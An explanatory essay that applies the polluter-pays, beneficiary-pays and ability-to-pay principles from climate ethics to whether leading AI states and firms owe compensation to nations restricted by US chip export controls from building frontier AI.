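# Who should pay nations that are barred from building frontier AI: the polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles

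## Restricted nations and the three principles

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few companies build them, and most of those are in the United States or China, although Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, also counted companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that were trying to catch up. Many countries don't build frontier AI because they lack the money, electricity or engineers. The United States also limits some of these countries' access to the chips used to train frontier models, because it fears what they or others might do with the models. A restricted nation is a country under such limits or one that has signed an agreement not to build frontier AI.

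A country that stays out of frontier AI development may lose a good deal, while any added safety benefits everyone. Nobody seems to have published a full answer to whether anyone owes the country money for that, and if so, who. But philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question, who should pay for the damage that greenhouse gases do. Three answers have dominated: those who caused the problem, those who gained from what caused it, and those who can best afford to pay. Applying these answers to AI takes some care, because their defenders were writing about greenhouse gas emissions.

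### How chip controls restrict a nation

Restrictions on a country's AI development rarely forbid the country from doing anything. American export controls bind the sellers of chips, which makes the hardware hard to get but does not outlaw training a model in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs the controls, requires a licence to send chips above performance thresholds it sets to certain places or customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes how BIS has widened the controls, with some reversals, since October 2022. The current version, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026.

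Some of the rules depend on the chips' destination. Sellers now need a licence to ship the covered chips to anybody in about 45 countries, up from about 40 before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on to customers whom Washington wants to exclude. Companies with American parents are exempt in those five countries, subject to some reporting. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips that a Malaysian competitor needs Washington's permission to buy.

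Other controls apply to any company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever it operates. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists embargoed countries including China, Iran, North Korea, Afghanistan, Cambodia, Haiti, Nicaragua and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Several of these would presumably not be building frontier models whatever the rules were.

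The November rule also controls renting, because a Chinese company could get a lot of computing done without importing any chips by paying for time in a data centre in a third country. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing capacity. The capacity of linked sites is added together. If the data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows. BIS is concerned that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts capacity used only to recommend products or posts because it does not see the same danger there. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

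Designing one's own chips is not an easy way round this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip factories now need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer. Designers in many countries, including Israel, are ineligible for one of the two categories of recognised designer.

But a licence requirement is not a ban, and the terms vary a great deal. For the United Arab Emirates, BIS starts from a presumption of approval. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, and began to judge applications case by case. One condition is that China and Macau together receive no more than half the quantity that goes to American customers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military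 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. But Beijing itself limits imports of the H200 to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia has meanwhile stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. So China lacks some chips because the United States withholds them and others because China itself refuses to import them, and it is hard to see how a country could claim payment for those it refuses.

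The list of restricted nations is not settled either. The November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing scheme and controlled the export of some models' weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). BIS never enforced the earlier rule. Yet TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that on 20 November President Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, because chip exports had let other countries catch up, and that he had not yet talked to his advisers about it. Such a ban would affect countries that are on none of the present lists. Proposed treaties to limit AI development would restrict many more.

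### Three different complaints

A restricted nation can complain of harm from other countries' AI. Someone may use an American or Chinese model to attack its hospitals' computers, or an AI system's failure may cause harm across borders. But New Zealand, which is on none of the American lists, could make the same complaint, so it doesn't depend on being restricted.

A restricted country can complain of losing the growth, profits, tax revenue and skills it would have gained from developing frontier AI itself. The restriction does cause this loss, to the extent that the country would otherwise have succeeded. Nobody knows how large the loss is. Dennis and colleagues cite economists who expect AI to have a modest effect on growth and others who want governments to plan for an enormous one. It is also uncertain what share of the gains goes to the countries that build the systems rather than those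 that only use them.

A restricted nation can also complain of dependence. Dennis and colleagues note that AI development is so concentrated that most nations may come to rely on foreign systems for growth and public services while having little say in how those systems develop. This complaint would hold even if the foreign systems were cheap and excellent. Other nations could make it too, but restricted nations are worse off because they can't try to build their own frontier systems. Money is a rather poor remedy, because a country that fears a foreign supplier may one day cut off the AI its tax office uses wants guarantees, or a system of its own, more than compensation.

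The question of who should pay restricted nations is therefore mainly about forgone gains, the loss that the restriction itself causes and that money could in principle compensate for. Harm from AI raises familiar problems of liability that are the same for victims in any country, and dependence calls for something other than payment.

The existing literature on transferring AI's benefits to poorer countries mostly addresses questions other than who should pay restricted nations. Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries access to the resources, systems or profits of advanced AI. Dennis and colleagues sort the calls for it by motive: economic development, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the countries doing the sharing. None of these motives involves paying a debt. Dennis and colleagues leave open which responsibilities should fall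 on whom, and observe that export controls work against the most direct kind of sharing, that of chips. Compensation is a payment owed for a loss, whereas a payment that a leading state makes merely to win another's agreement is an inducement, which requires no theory of who is at fault.

### The principles in a flooded building

If a pipe bursts in an upstairs flat and the water brings down the ceiling of the flat below, someone has to pay for a new ceiling.

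Under the polluter-pays principle, those who caused a problem pay to deal with it. For example, a man who fitted a pipe that leaks into the flat below pays for the damage. Mintz-Woo's survey of the climate debate, *Compensation Duties* (2023), sums up the intuition as "you break it, you bought it".

Now suppose that the man died long before the pipe failed. He had used cheap plumbing and spent the savings on a handsome kitchen, which his daughter inherited with the flat. She had no part in the plumbing, but she would have to pay under the beneficiary-pays principle, which holds that those who gained from what caused a problem should bear its cost even if they did not cause it. Mintz-Woo's own definition is narrower, covering only enrichment from *unjust* contributions to climate change. The difference matters for AI because it is far from obvious that a company that trains a frontier model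 has committed an injustice, and even less obvious that its customers have profited from one.

Finally, suppose that the daughter is penniless, the kitchen is worthless, and a wealthy surgeon with no connection to the pipe lives on the top floor. Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources bear the cost, regardless of what caused it. The surgeon pays because the ceiling needs mending and she can pay for the repair without hardship.

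Polluter pays and beneficiary pays are *backward-looking* because applying them requires knowing who fitted the pipe, or who has the kitchen and where the money for it came from. Ability to pay is *forward-looking* because it depends only on who is best placed to cover the cost now. Mintz-Woo describes it as a backstop in case the objections to the other two are decisive. The story of the flat follows the debate fairly closely. Philosophers took up polluter pays early, ran into trouble over emitters who had died or could not have known what they were doing, and turned to the beneficiaries partly for that reason.

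The building resembles AI more closely if, after the flood, the residents vote to bar anyone on the lower floors from installing a new bathroom. A first-floor family that had been planning one has suffered no water damage, but it loses the bathroom to a precaution that protects the whole building. How polluter pays applies to the family depends on what counts as the problem. The people who already have bathrooms caused the risk of floods, while the people who voted for the ban caused the family's loss. In the case of American chip controls the two groups overlap, since the United States both hosts most of the leading companies and writes the rules, but they need not.

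Mintz-Woo also rejects two assumptions behind the usual climate debate: that climate change does the world more harm than good, and that all emitting is unjust. Mintz-Woo instead proposes a fourth principle, under which emitters pay for the harms they do to others and are paid for the benefits. Whether or not that principle is right, the two assumptions look even weaker for AI, because the companies that may be creating a danger are also selling services that people in poor countries want.

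### Where the principles come from

Polluter pays began in economics and trade policy. When a factory's smoke costs its neighbours money, economists call that cost an externality, because the factory causes it but does not pay it. The standard remedy is a tax that makes the factory pay. *How to Enforce the Polluter-Pays Principle* (Pinto-Bazurco 2022) traces the idea from there to a 1968 Council of Europe declaration on air pollution, and then to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich industrial countries. In 1972 the OECD recommended that polluters pay for the prevention and control measures that public authorities decide on, so that the prices of goods reflect the expense. Its stated aims were the sensible use of scarce resources and undistorted trade, and did not include justice to victims. Mintz-Woo dates the OECD's adoption of the principle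 to November 1974 and counts compensation among the costs it covers, but the principle already appears by name in the 1972 text, where it concerns prevention and control.

Twenty years later, at the 1992 Earth Summit, governments included a cautious version in the Rio Declaration. Principle 16 asks governments to work towards making polluters bear, "in principle", the cost of their pollution, with regard for the public interest and without distorting international trade. The polluter-pays principle is firmly established in European Union law but much weaker elsewhere. Pinto-Bazurco reports that the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement do not mention it, and that it is not a norm of customary international law. A restricted nation that invoked it against a foreign government today would be making a moral argument rather than a legal one.

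Principle 7 of the same declaration contains the phrase *common but differentiated responsibilities*. All states share responsibility for the global environment, but developed countries accept a larger share on two grounds: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the technology and money they command. The negotiators put both grounds, one backward-looking and the other forward-looking, in a single sentence. Pinto-Bazurco distinguishes this principle, which he reads as concerning what states owe, from polluter pays, which he reads as concerning the individual responsibility of whoever did the damage.

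A founding text on who should bear environmental costs is "Global Environment and International Inequality", which the political philosopher Henry Shue published in 1999. Shue worked from three everyday ideas of fairness. A party that has imposed costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens afterwards, at least enough to cancel the advantage it took. Among parties who all have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most should contribute the most. And where there is enough to go round, nobody should have to fall below a decent minimum. Shue argued that all three ideas lead to the same conclusion, that the wealthy industrialised states should bear the initial costs of protecting the global environment. Mintz-Woo counts Shue among the early defenders of polluter pays, and the second idea is ability to pay. Shue did not list beneficiary pays as a separate principle,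 and the earliest work that Mintz-Woo cites for it is from 2000.

The convergence Shue describes made the choice between principles seem less urgent for climate change. If the big emitters, the main beneficiaries and the rich countries are mostly the same, they can be asked to pay before anyone settles which principle is right. The principles are more likely to point to different countries for AI. Norway is rich but hosts no leading AI company, while China hosts several, is much poorer per head and is itself under the chip controls.

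### Who might get the bill

Choosing one of the principles still leaves open who should pay. Mintz-Woo notes that all of them can apply to individuals, regions, firms or states. Pinto-Bazurco illustrates the difficulty with a car, where "the polluter pays" does not settle whether the manufacturer or the driver is responsible for the exhaust.

The three main candidates to pay in the case of AI are the leading states, which host the companies building frontier AI; the frontier firms, which are those companies; and the people who benefit from advanced AI, such as shareholders, employees and customers. The same principle can be used to argue for charging each of them. Under polluter pays, the firm trained the model, the state let it do so and protected its lead, and the customers' subscriptions paid for the next model. Under beneficiary pays, the firm gets revenue, the state gets taxes and a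 strategic advantage, and the customers get cheaper services. Ability to pay seems to favour charging states, because they can tax, but some frontier firms and some of their shareholders are also very rich, and the principle also applies to wealthy states that have nothing to do with AI.

Customers are an awkward case for the beneficiary-pays principle. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries, as Dennis and colleagues point out, and these include many countries on the American lists. If "those who benefit" means everyone who uses frontier AI, people in the nations that were supposed to receive the money would pay part of it.

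## The case that those who created the danger should pay

A restricted nation could argue that the leading states and frontier firms owe it money because they caused the problem. For that argument to work, it has to show that their conduct made the restriction necessary, not just that they reached frontier AI first.

Climate ethics has a worked-out argument of this form. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), the political theorist Simon Caney asked who should bear two kinds of climate change costs. Adaptation burdens are the costs of coping with a warmer world, such as sea walls and malaria drugs. Mitigation burdens are what people give up by burning less fossil fuel than they otherwise would.

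A nation that forgoes frontier AI bears a burden much like that of climate mitigation, because it gives up the gains from an activity that would endanger others. Caney holds that those who have emitted more than their fair share should make up for it by mitigating or by paying for adaptation. He also counts a rich country's spending on clean power in a poor country as a mitigation cost to the rich country. His version of polluter pays is therefore compatible with the view that those who did the damage should help pay for other people's restraint.

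### What the principle requires

Someone who tips rubbish into the street should clear it up. Caney calls this the micro-version of the polluter-pays principle, in which one actor causes one identifiable mess. Nobody can trace a particular heatwave to a particular power station, so for climate change he turns to a macro-version, in which those who together caused a problem each pay in proportion to their contribution.

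The danger from AI has the same structure. A fairly small group of companies and governments created it together, but nobody can say how much of it came from one company's training run in 2023. A restricted nation would therefore have to rely on the macro-version, which has less support in law. Caney notes that the European Union's 2004 directive on environmental liability adopts the micro-version and expressly rejects the macro-version.

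Caney also points out that the principle is incomplete without an account of what people may do without owing anything. If everyone has a right to emit a little, someone who stays within that allowance owes nothing, and anyone else owes according to how far they exceeded it. Eric Neumayer, one of the writers Caney discusses, would give every human being an equal share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, whenever and wherever they live. Caney leaves the size of the allowance open. For AI, there is no agreed unit for measuring such an allowance.

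### Dead, ignorant or unborn

Mintz-Woo sets out the usual objections to charging past emitters, which are that many are dead, that many could not have known the harm they were causing, and that their victims would not otherwise have existed. All three rely on the long history of fossil fuels, and AI's history is short.

People have been burning coal on an industrial scale for two centuries, so many of the early emitters are dead and can't be charged. One reply is that the emitters were countries, such as Britain, that still exist. Caney thinks this is unfair to the people who live in Britain now, who took no part in the decision and might have strongly objected to it. He imagines a family that sent its son to Eton several generations ago while another family sent theirs to an ordinary school. He says it would be bizarre to give the first family's child a worse education today to make up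 for this. He also doesn't think today's emitters should cover their predecessors' share, because they would then be paying for more than they emitted.

OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. Most of the people who built these companies are still alive, so nobody has to decide whether the living can inherit a debt from the dead. Part of Caney's worry remains if a state pays, since taxpayers who opposed building frontier AI would contribute alongside those who supported it, but that is true of most public spending.

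The objection from ignorance does more damage to the climate argument. Peter Singer thinks that emitters could no longer plead ignorance after about 1990, and Neumayer puts the date in the mid-1980s. The International Court of Justice, in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, cites an estimate that 58 per cent of all human emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came before 1990. If ignorance excuses those emissions, more than half of the debt disappears.

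Henry Shue answered that it would be wrong to punish people for harm they could not have foreseen, but not wrong to make them pay for it. Caney doesn't see why a financial burden is fair where a punishment would not be, and he thinks Shue attends only to the interests of the victims. Mintz-Woo reports another answer, that ignorance doesn't excuse people who would have done the same thing with full knowledge. Mintz-Woo also gives the rejoinder that although emitters carried on after 1990, this doesn't prove their grandparents would have done so if they had known.

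AI developers gave many of the warnings about AI themselves, so they can hardly claim ignorance of the danger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) collects several of these warnings. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, now puts it above 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extinction-level event. Elon Musk has said that he dragged his feet on AI for years, until he concluded that it would happen with or without him and he would "rather be a participant". So there is no need to guess what AI developers would have done had they known of the danger.

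Being warned of a danger is not the same as knowing about it, though. The International Court of Justice called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", whereas technical experts and policymakers still dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would come about (Ha-Chi Tran, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026). A developer might honestly say that it never believed the warnings. But supporters of the restrictions can't use that defence. A government that withholds chips because advanced models could help someone make weapons can't also claim that it didn't know its own companies' models were dangerous.

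The objection about unborn victims comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose we build a factory that will leak poison in 300 years. The factory changes where people live and work, so it changes who meets whom and when they have children. The people the poison harms would never have been born without the factory, so they can't say it made them worse off. Mintz-Woo lists this among the objections to the polluter-pays principle. Caney uses the same reasoning against the claim that people in rich countries today are better off than they would have been without industrialisation.

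The non-identity problem has little bearing on AI for now, because the engineers, workers and taxpayers who lose out when Malaysia can't get chips are already alive. If the restrictions last for generations, the problem will come back, but by then the Malaysian state could claim compensation, since it would presumably have existed without the restrictions.

Caney concludes that the polluter-pays principle can't deal with emissions from people who cannot pay, should not be expected to pay, or will not pay. For AI, only the last group poses a serious problem. No court could compel the United States or China to compensate countries barred from building frontier AI, and Caney's solution to non-payment is to have the most advantaged pay instead, which is a form of the ability-to-pay principle.

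### From danger to debt

The argument for charging the leaders combines Caney's principle with claims about AI that he never discussed. Its steps are:

1. By developing frontier AI, the leading states and firms made AI dangerous.
2. Because AI is dangerous, the world has to limit who develops it.
3. The limits cost latecomers gains that they would otherwise have had.
4. Those who make a precaution necessary should bear its cost.

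Therefore the leaders should compensate the latecomers.

Someone who thinks frontier AI is safe will reject the first step, but will also see no reason for the limits. The third step is true to the extent that the latecomers would have succeeded. The fourth is the macro-version of polluter pays, applied to the cost of prevention. The problem is the move from the first step to the second, because the meaning of "dangerous" changes. In the first step it describes systems that the leaders have built, and in the second it describes a system that the latecomer has not built yet. The leaders owe the latecomer for its restraint only if their actions are the reason its project would be dangerous.

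The connection is clear with carbon dioxide. Suppose the atmosphere can take 100 units before the warming becomes intolerable, and two countries of equal size share it. One burns 80 units before the other industrialises. That leaves the second country 20 units, which is 30 less than an equal share. Writers in Neumayer's tradition complain on behalf of developing countries that industrialised nations have used up more than their share of a common resource. If Britain and America had never burned any coal, India could burn a great deal today without much harm to anyone.

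Now suppose that every attempt to build a frontier AI system carries a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, regardless of who makes it or how many came before, and that the world bars any project with a risk above 1 per cent. The latecomer has to stop, but it would have to stop even if it were the first country ever to try, so the leaders didn't use up anything it needed. Carbon emitted decades ago may still be warming the planet, but a reckless training run that turned out to be harmless leaves no risk behind.

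So the argument depends on whether danger from AI builds up as carbon does.

### Whether AI risk accumulates

One way the leading developers may have added to the danger is by spreading their methods. They discover techniques, publish some of them, and train engineers who later move elsewhere, which makes it cheaper for the next developer to reach a dangerous level of capability. A project in a middle-income country is more worrying than it would have been ten years ago partly because of what American and Chinese companies have found out since. But the same discoveries gave the latecomer the opportunity that it now complains of losing, so leaders who are blamed for spreading the danger can also claim some credit for that opportunity.

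Stolen or published model weights look more like carbon emissions, because nobody can recall the copies and they remain available to anyone who wants to misuse them. Tran describes a related way that harm spreads. Many companies build products on a few base models, so a fault in one of them turns up in hospitals, banks and government offices in many countries. Harmful outputs can also end up in the data that developers use to train later systems.

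This stock of leaked models may not make a new project more dangerous. If everyone already has capable models, one more developer may add little danger, and it might be more sensible to lift the restriction than to pay nations for accepting it. Carbon is different, because another tonne does damage however many tonnes are already in the atmosphere. The leaked models support the latecomer's claim only if they have brought some threshold closer, for example because the people who defend hospitals and power grids can cope with only so many attackers.

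The third possibility is racing. Friedman describes frontier firms that might all prefer to go more slowly, but can't trust each other to do the same. Each therefore has a reason to spend less on safety. Another competitor would make this worse because the firms are already racing. A fourth or fifth careful developer might be tolerable in a calm industry with wide margins for error, but the leaders have used up those margins by racing.

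Something similar could be true even without a race, if the total risk depends on how many developers are active at once. Suppose a bridge can hold three lorries and three are parked on it. A fourth driver can't cross because they are there, even though their earlier crossings did the bridge no harm. The fourth driver has a reasonable complaint against the other three, and it gets stronger the longer they stay.

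Racing and crowding seem to be the best grounds for saying that the leaders made the latecomers' restraint necessary, but they support a different kind of debt from the one in the climate debate. A country's past carbon emissions stay in the air after it stops emitting, whereas a firm that stops developing frontier AI no longer adds to the racing or crowding. The payment would therefore be a charge on current frontier developers for as long as they continue, not a bill for everything since 2015. Stolen or published weights are the exception, since a company that let them out would remain responsible for them even after closing its laboratory.

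If the risk does accumulate, the leading nations owe something, though the amount would be difficult to work out. Caney's point about allowances implies that a leader owes compensation only for exceeding its fair share of the danger. If every nation had a right to one careful project, the United States would have exceeded its allowance, but a country with a single laboratory would not have. China, which hosts frontier firms and is also under the chip controls, would both owe compensation and be owed it.

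A country that leads in AI could also lower what it owes by reducing the danger. It could guard its models' weights better or agree to slow down. If that allowed other countries to develop more AI of their own, they might value it more than money.

### If the danger belongs to each project

If instead the risk doesn't accumulate, and a new frontier project is too dangerous in itself, the polluter-pays principle gives the latecomer no claim. A chemical plant barred from discharging arsenic into a river loses money but nothing it had a right to, and the other factories on the river don't owe it compensation.

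However, the other factories must also stop discharging arsenic. If a project is dangerous enough to forbid in Brazil, an equally dangerous project in California should be forbidden too. When the leaders carry on, the restricted nation can object that they have exempted themselves from a rule they apply to others, and the obvious remedy is for them to obey it.

The leaders might answer that their projects are safer than a newcomer's would be. Tran partly supports this, observing that governments differ widely in their ability to audit and oversee complex AI systems, and that countries with weak oversight may become sources of harm to others. It may well be better to have a few experienced developers than many inexperienced ones. But the leaders would be judging their own case, and even if they are right, a country that accepts their exclusive position could fairly ask them to pay for it.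 The payment would be based on what they gain from that position, not on how much danger they had caused.

The United States caused the loss by writing the chip controls, but causing a loss isn't enough to make someone a polluter. A polluter-pays claim still has to show who created the accumulated danger. A harbourmaster who quarantines a ship with plague on board costs its owner a good deal of money, but few people would say that he had polluted anything. If the restriction is justified, the owner's loss results from protecting the port, and the port might reasonably share it. If the restriction is unjustified, for example because Washington is really protecting American companies from competition, the restricted nation has a straightforward complaint of wrongdoing and doesn't need to argue about who made AI dangerous.

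### Liability for damage

Legal proposals on who should pay for dangerous AI mostly cover damage that an AI system has already done. They also apply the polluter-pays principle, in a form closer to Caney's micro-version, but would do very little for restricted nations.

The American law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer was not careless. He would treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts already treat blasting with explosives. He worries that a company can't pay for a catastrophe and that after one there might be no court to make it pay. So he proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to being much worse.

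Friedman starts from the same difficulty, which is that a company can pay no more than it owns, and the victims bear the rest. Estimates put the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at 16 trillion dollars, and no AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale. Friedman proposes that when one frontier firm causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier firms should cover the rest. He takes the idea from American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from things like computing power, model size and AI revenue. Firms would then have a reason to watch one another and to share safety tools.

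Spreading the cost might encourage recklessness, since a careless firm would know that its rivals would pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the other firms should pay nothing until the one responsible has run out of money. He adds that firms already take risks at the public's expense under present law. He also concedes that shared liability does nothing by itself, because some other rule, such as Weil's strict liability, must first establish that a firm is liable.

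Tran deals with harm that crosses borders, where even a simple case can be hard to bring. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the local company is probably liable, but the law on the American one is unsettled. Tran looks for precedents in other industries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines, including people in countries with weak courts, without asking them to prove that anyone was at fault. For nuclear power, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable, required them to buy private insurance up to a limit, and backed that insurance with a government guarantee.

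Tran is wary of copying either. Vaccines are a public good in a way that a company's AI products may not be, and a government guarantee could leave the public with the losses while the companies keep the profits. The case for public money is stronger where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, as seems true of some leading states. Tran does not design an institution, because the political obstacles to a binding international agreement are too great.

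All of these schemes would pay only the victims of incidents, and Tran's analysis expressly concerns third parties who have suffered harm. A nation that stays out of frontier AI does not become a victim by doing so, and if its restraint works, there will be fewer incidents and the schemes will pay out less. A Kenyan hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack could claim under a good cross-border scheme, but so could a hospital anywhere else.

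Weil's punitive damages come closest to charging developers for danger itself, because they depend on what might have happened, but they would go to whoever won the lawsuit. Friedman's formula could be more useful if a government used it to set an annual levy on risky development, since firms would then pay for the danger they create whether or not anything went wrong. He doesn't propose this, and it would still take a separate argument to show that restricted nations should receive the proceeds.

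### The International Court of Justice on reparation

The climate opinion of the International Court of Justice is the nearest thing to an authoritative statement on what states owe each other for a shared danger. In July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the Court advised that states must take all reasonable steps to prevent significant harm from climate change, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so may have to make full reparation, which, in the words of an older judgment the Court quoted, must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act".

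The opinion favoured claimants more than many governments would have liked. The Court said that scientists can work out each state's total contribution, past and present, and that an injured state may pursue one responsible state without pursuing them all. This answered some governments' argument that nobody can be responsible for a harm to which everyone has contributed. The Court also said that causation can be proved in climate cases but should not simply be presumed. The claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, a standard the judges thought flexible enough for such cases. Where the extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum within the range the evidence supports.

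This would help a restricted nation somewhat, since its claim would not fail merely because several leading states were to blame or because its loss was hard to quantify. But the Court was describing the consequences of breaking the law. Some participants asked it to consider damage from lawful acts as well, and it declined because it did not read the General Assembly's question as covering such damage. The Court said the wrong lies in causing significant harm by failing to meet an international obligation, not in emitting greenhouse gases as such.

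A corresponding obligation is hard to find for AI. States have no general duty to sell one another advanced chips, and the other parties to a treaty do a nation no wrong by holding it to its promise to give up frontier development. The duty to prevent harm that the Court applied concerns the environment. Someone might extend it to a government that fails to control a dangerous AI developer, but only states that had suffered damage could then demand reparation for themselves. The Court held that an uninjured state may demand that the wrongdoing stop and may ask for reparation on behalf of the victims, but cannot claim any for itself. A country that had merely forgone development would be in that position.

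The judges also observed that where states have followed the polluter-pays principle, they have mostly made private companies strictly liable for particular hazardous activities. The opinion is advisory, and Dawn's *World's top court paves way for climate reparations* reports that it carries moral and political weight but binds nobody, and that any reparation would depend on the facts of each case. States created the climate loss and damage fund through negotiation, not through this kind of law, and it gives money to countries without establishing who was at fault.

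### Paying for harms, then receiving for benefits

Frontier firms do people a lot of good as well as creating danger. Some of that good is free, and it seems one-sided to charge the firms for the harm while ignoring the benefit. Mintz-Woo's fourth principle, "polluter pays, then receives", developed with the economist Justin Leroux, addresses this problem for climate change.

Each tonne of carbon affects many people. Most of the effects are bad, but Swedish hotels may get more summer visitors as Spain becomes too hot, and vineyards may do better in British Columbia. Both the good and the bad effects are externalities. Under Mintz-Woo and Leroux's principle, the emitter pays for the harms in proportion to their size, and may collect from those who gained only after it has paid.

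Not all winners from climate change have to pay. Passive winners, who gain without changing anything they do, owe the emitter for the improvement. A farmer whose grapes get better is one example. Active winners gain by doing something new, such as buying land further north or changing when they sow, and they keep what they make. Mintz-Woo gives a moral reason, that active winners have earned their gains, and a practical one, that a warming world needs people to adapt, and they won't if they have to hand over the profits.

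Mintz-Woo and Leroux do not discuss AI, but the principle fits AI better than carbon in some ways, because benefits probably make up a much larger share of AI's effects. An AI developer would first pay for the danger it creates, then receive something for benefits it was not paid for, such as discoveries that others use freely. It could not withhold the first payment on the grounds that the benefits cancel out the harm.

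The amount it could collect may be smaller than it seems. Customers have already paid for the services they use, so their gains are not externalities in the relevant sense. And nearly everyone who gains from AI does so actively, by learning to use it or by building something with it. A start-up in Nairobi that makes a product from a free model is like the farmer who moves north, and owes nothing. The passive winners are people such as patients whose disease becomes rarer because a researcher somewhere used AI to develop a vaccine. On the other hand, Mintz-Woo thinks that society could justifiably give extra money to an inventor who, for example, finds a better way to train doctors, because others gain so much from the invention. Frontier firms would say that they are inventors of this kind.

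Whether restricted nations would receive anything depends again on whether the danger accumulates across projects. If the leaders' racing makes a latecomer's restraint necessary, the latecomer's loss is one of the harms the leaders cause, and they should pay for it. If each project carries its own danger, the leaders did not cause that loss. But the polluter-pays principle does not treat emitting as wrong as long as the emitter pays for its effects. Applied evenly to AI, it would let a newcomer develop frontier systems on the same terms as the leaders, provided it paid for the risk to others.

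Friedman's point about catastrophes is an objection to this. A price works only if whoever causes the harm can pay it, and nobody could pay for a disaster that kills millions of people. That is a reason to use limits instead of prices, but it applies equally to OpenAI and a laboratory in Jakarta.

A restricted nation might also argue that good externalities should be paid for, just as bad ones should. By staying out of frontier AI it makes everyone else a little safer, and nobody pays it for that. But we don't usually owe people money for not endangering us. A driver who keeps to the speed limit can't charge his neighbours for it. He might reasonably ask for payment if some of them were driving as fast as they liked and had asked him to stay off the road so that they could do it more safely.

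## The case that those who gain should pay

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from someone else's restraint owe him something, even if nobody can say who created the danger. For example, if a driver stays off the road so that others can speed, they owe him something because his absence gets them home sooner.

The beneficiary-pays principle could help a restricted nation most where the polluter-pays principle doesn't support its claim to compensation. Even if the leading states haven't made a newcomer's project any riskier, they may still profit from that project not going ahead.

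### Why keeping a benefit might create a debt

In 2000, Eric Neumayer defended historical accountability for emissions by arguing that people in rich countries readily accept the high standard of living that past emissions brought them, so they can't disown the damage that came with it. The argument is intuitive, but it lacks a reason why enjoying a benefit should make someone responsible for the accompanying harm.

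The political theorist Daniel Butt argues in "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007) that people who innocently benefit from an injustice can owe compensation to its victims. In the kind of case he has in mind, a farmer diverts a stream to spite his neighbour, whose crops die. The water runs onto the land of a third farmer, who knew nothing of the plan and has her best harvest in years. The culprit has no money. On Butt's view, the third farmer should compensate the neighbour out of her windfall. If she really thinks the diversion was unjust, she should want its effects undone even though they benefit her. Although she did nothing wrong when the water arrived, it would be wrong for her to keep the proceeds. Mintz-Woo notes that writers disagree about where this duty comes from. Axel Gosseries traces it to the beneficiary's having accepted the benefit, while Butt, in a 2014 defence of the principle,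 traces it to her failure to give it up.

Edward Page applied the idea to governments in "Give It Up for Climate Change" (2012), arguing that the states that benefit most from the activities that cause climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. None of these works is about AI. A restricted nation citing them would have to say which benefit it means and whether that benefit came from an injustice.

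### Which gains count

Frontier AI brings ordinary gains to its sellers and users, such as subscription revenue for a company or a saved afternoon for a programmer. These gains give a restricted nation a weak claim to payment, because they would exist even if no nation were restricted. Customers would probably gain more without restrictions, since more developers would compete. In the flooded building, the upstairs residents would enjoy their baths just as much if the first-floor family had a bathroom too.

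Gains from exclusion are the benefits that leading states and frontier firms get because a restriction keeps others out. Suppose an upstairs resident starts charging the first-floor family to use her bathroom. Her income now depends on the ban. Something similar could happen in Malaysia, where the chip controls favour American cloud companies over local ones. If a Malaysian company lost a contract to an American one because it couldn't get enough chips, the American company would gain directly from the Malaysian company's loss.

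The restriction may also make people safer, if fewer dangerous projects go ahead. Everyone would share that benefit, including people in New Zealand and in the restricted nations.

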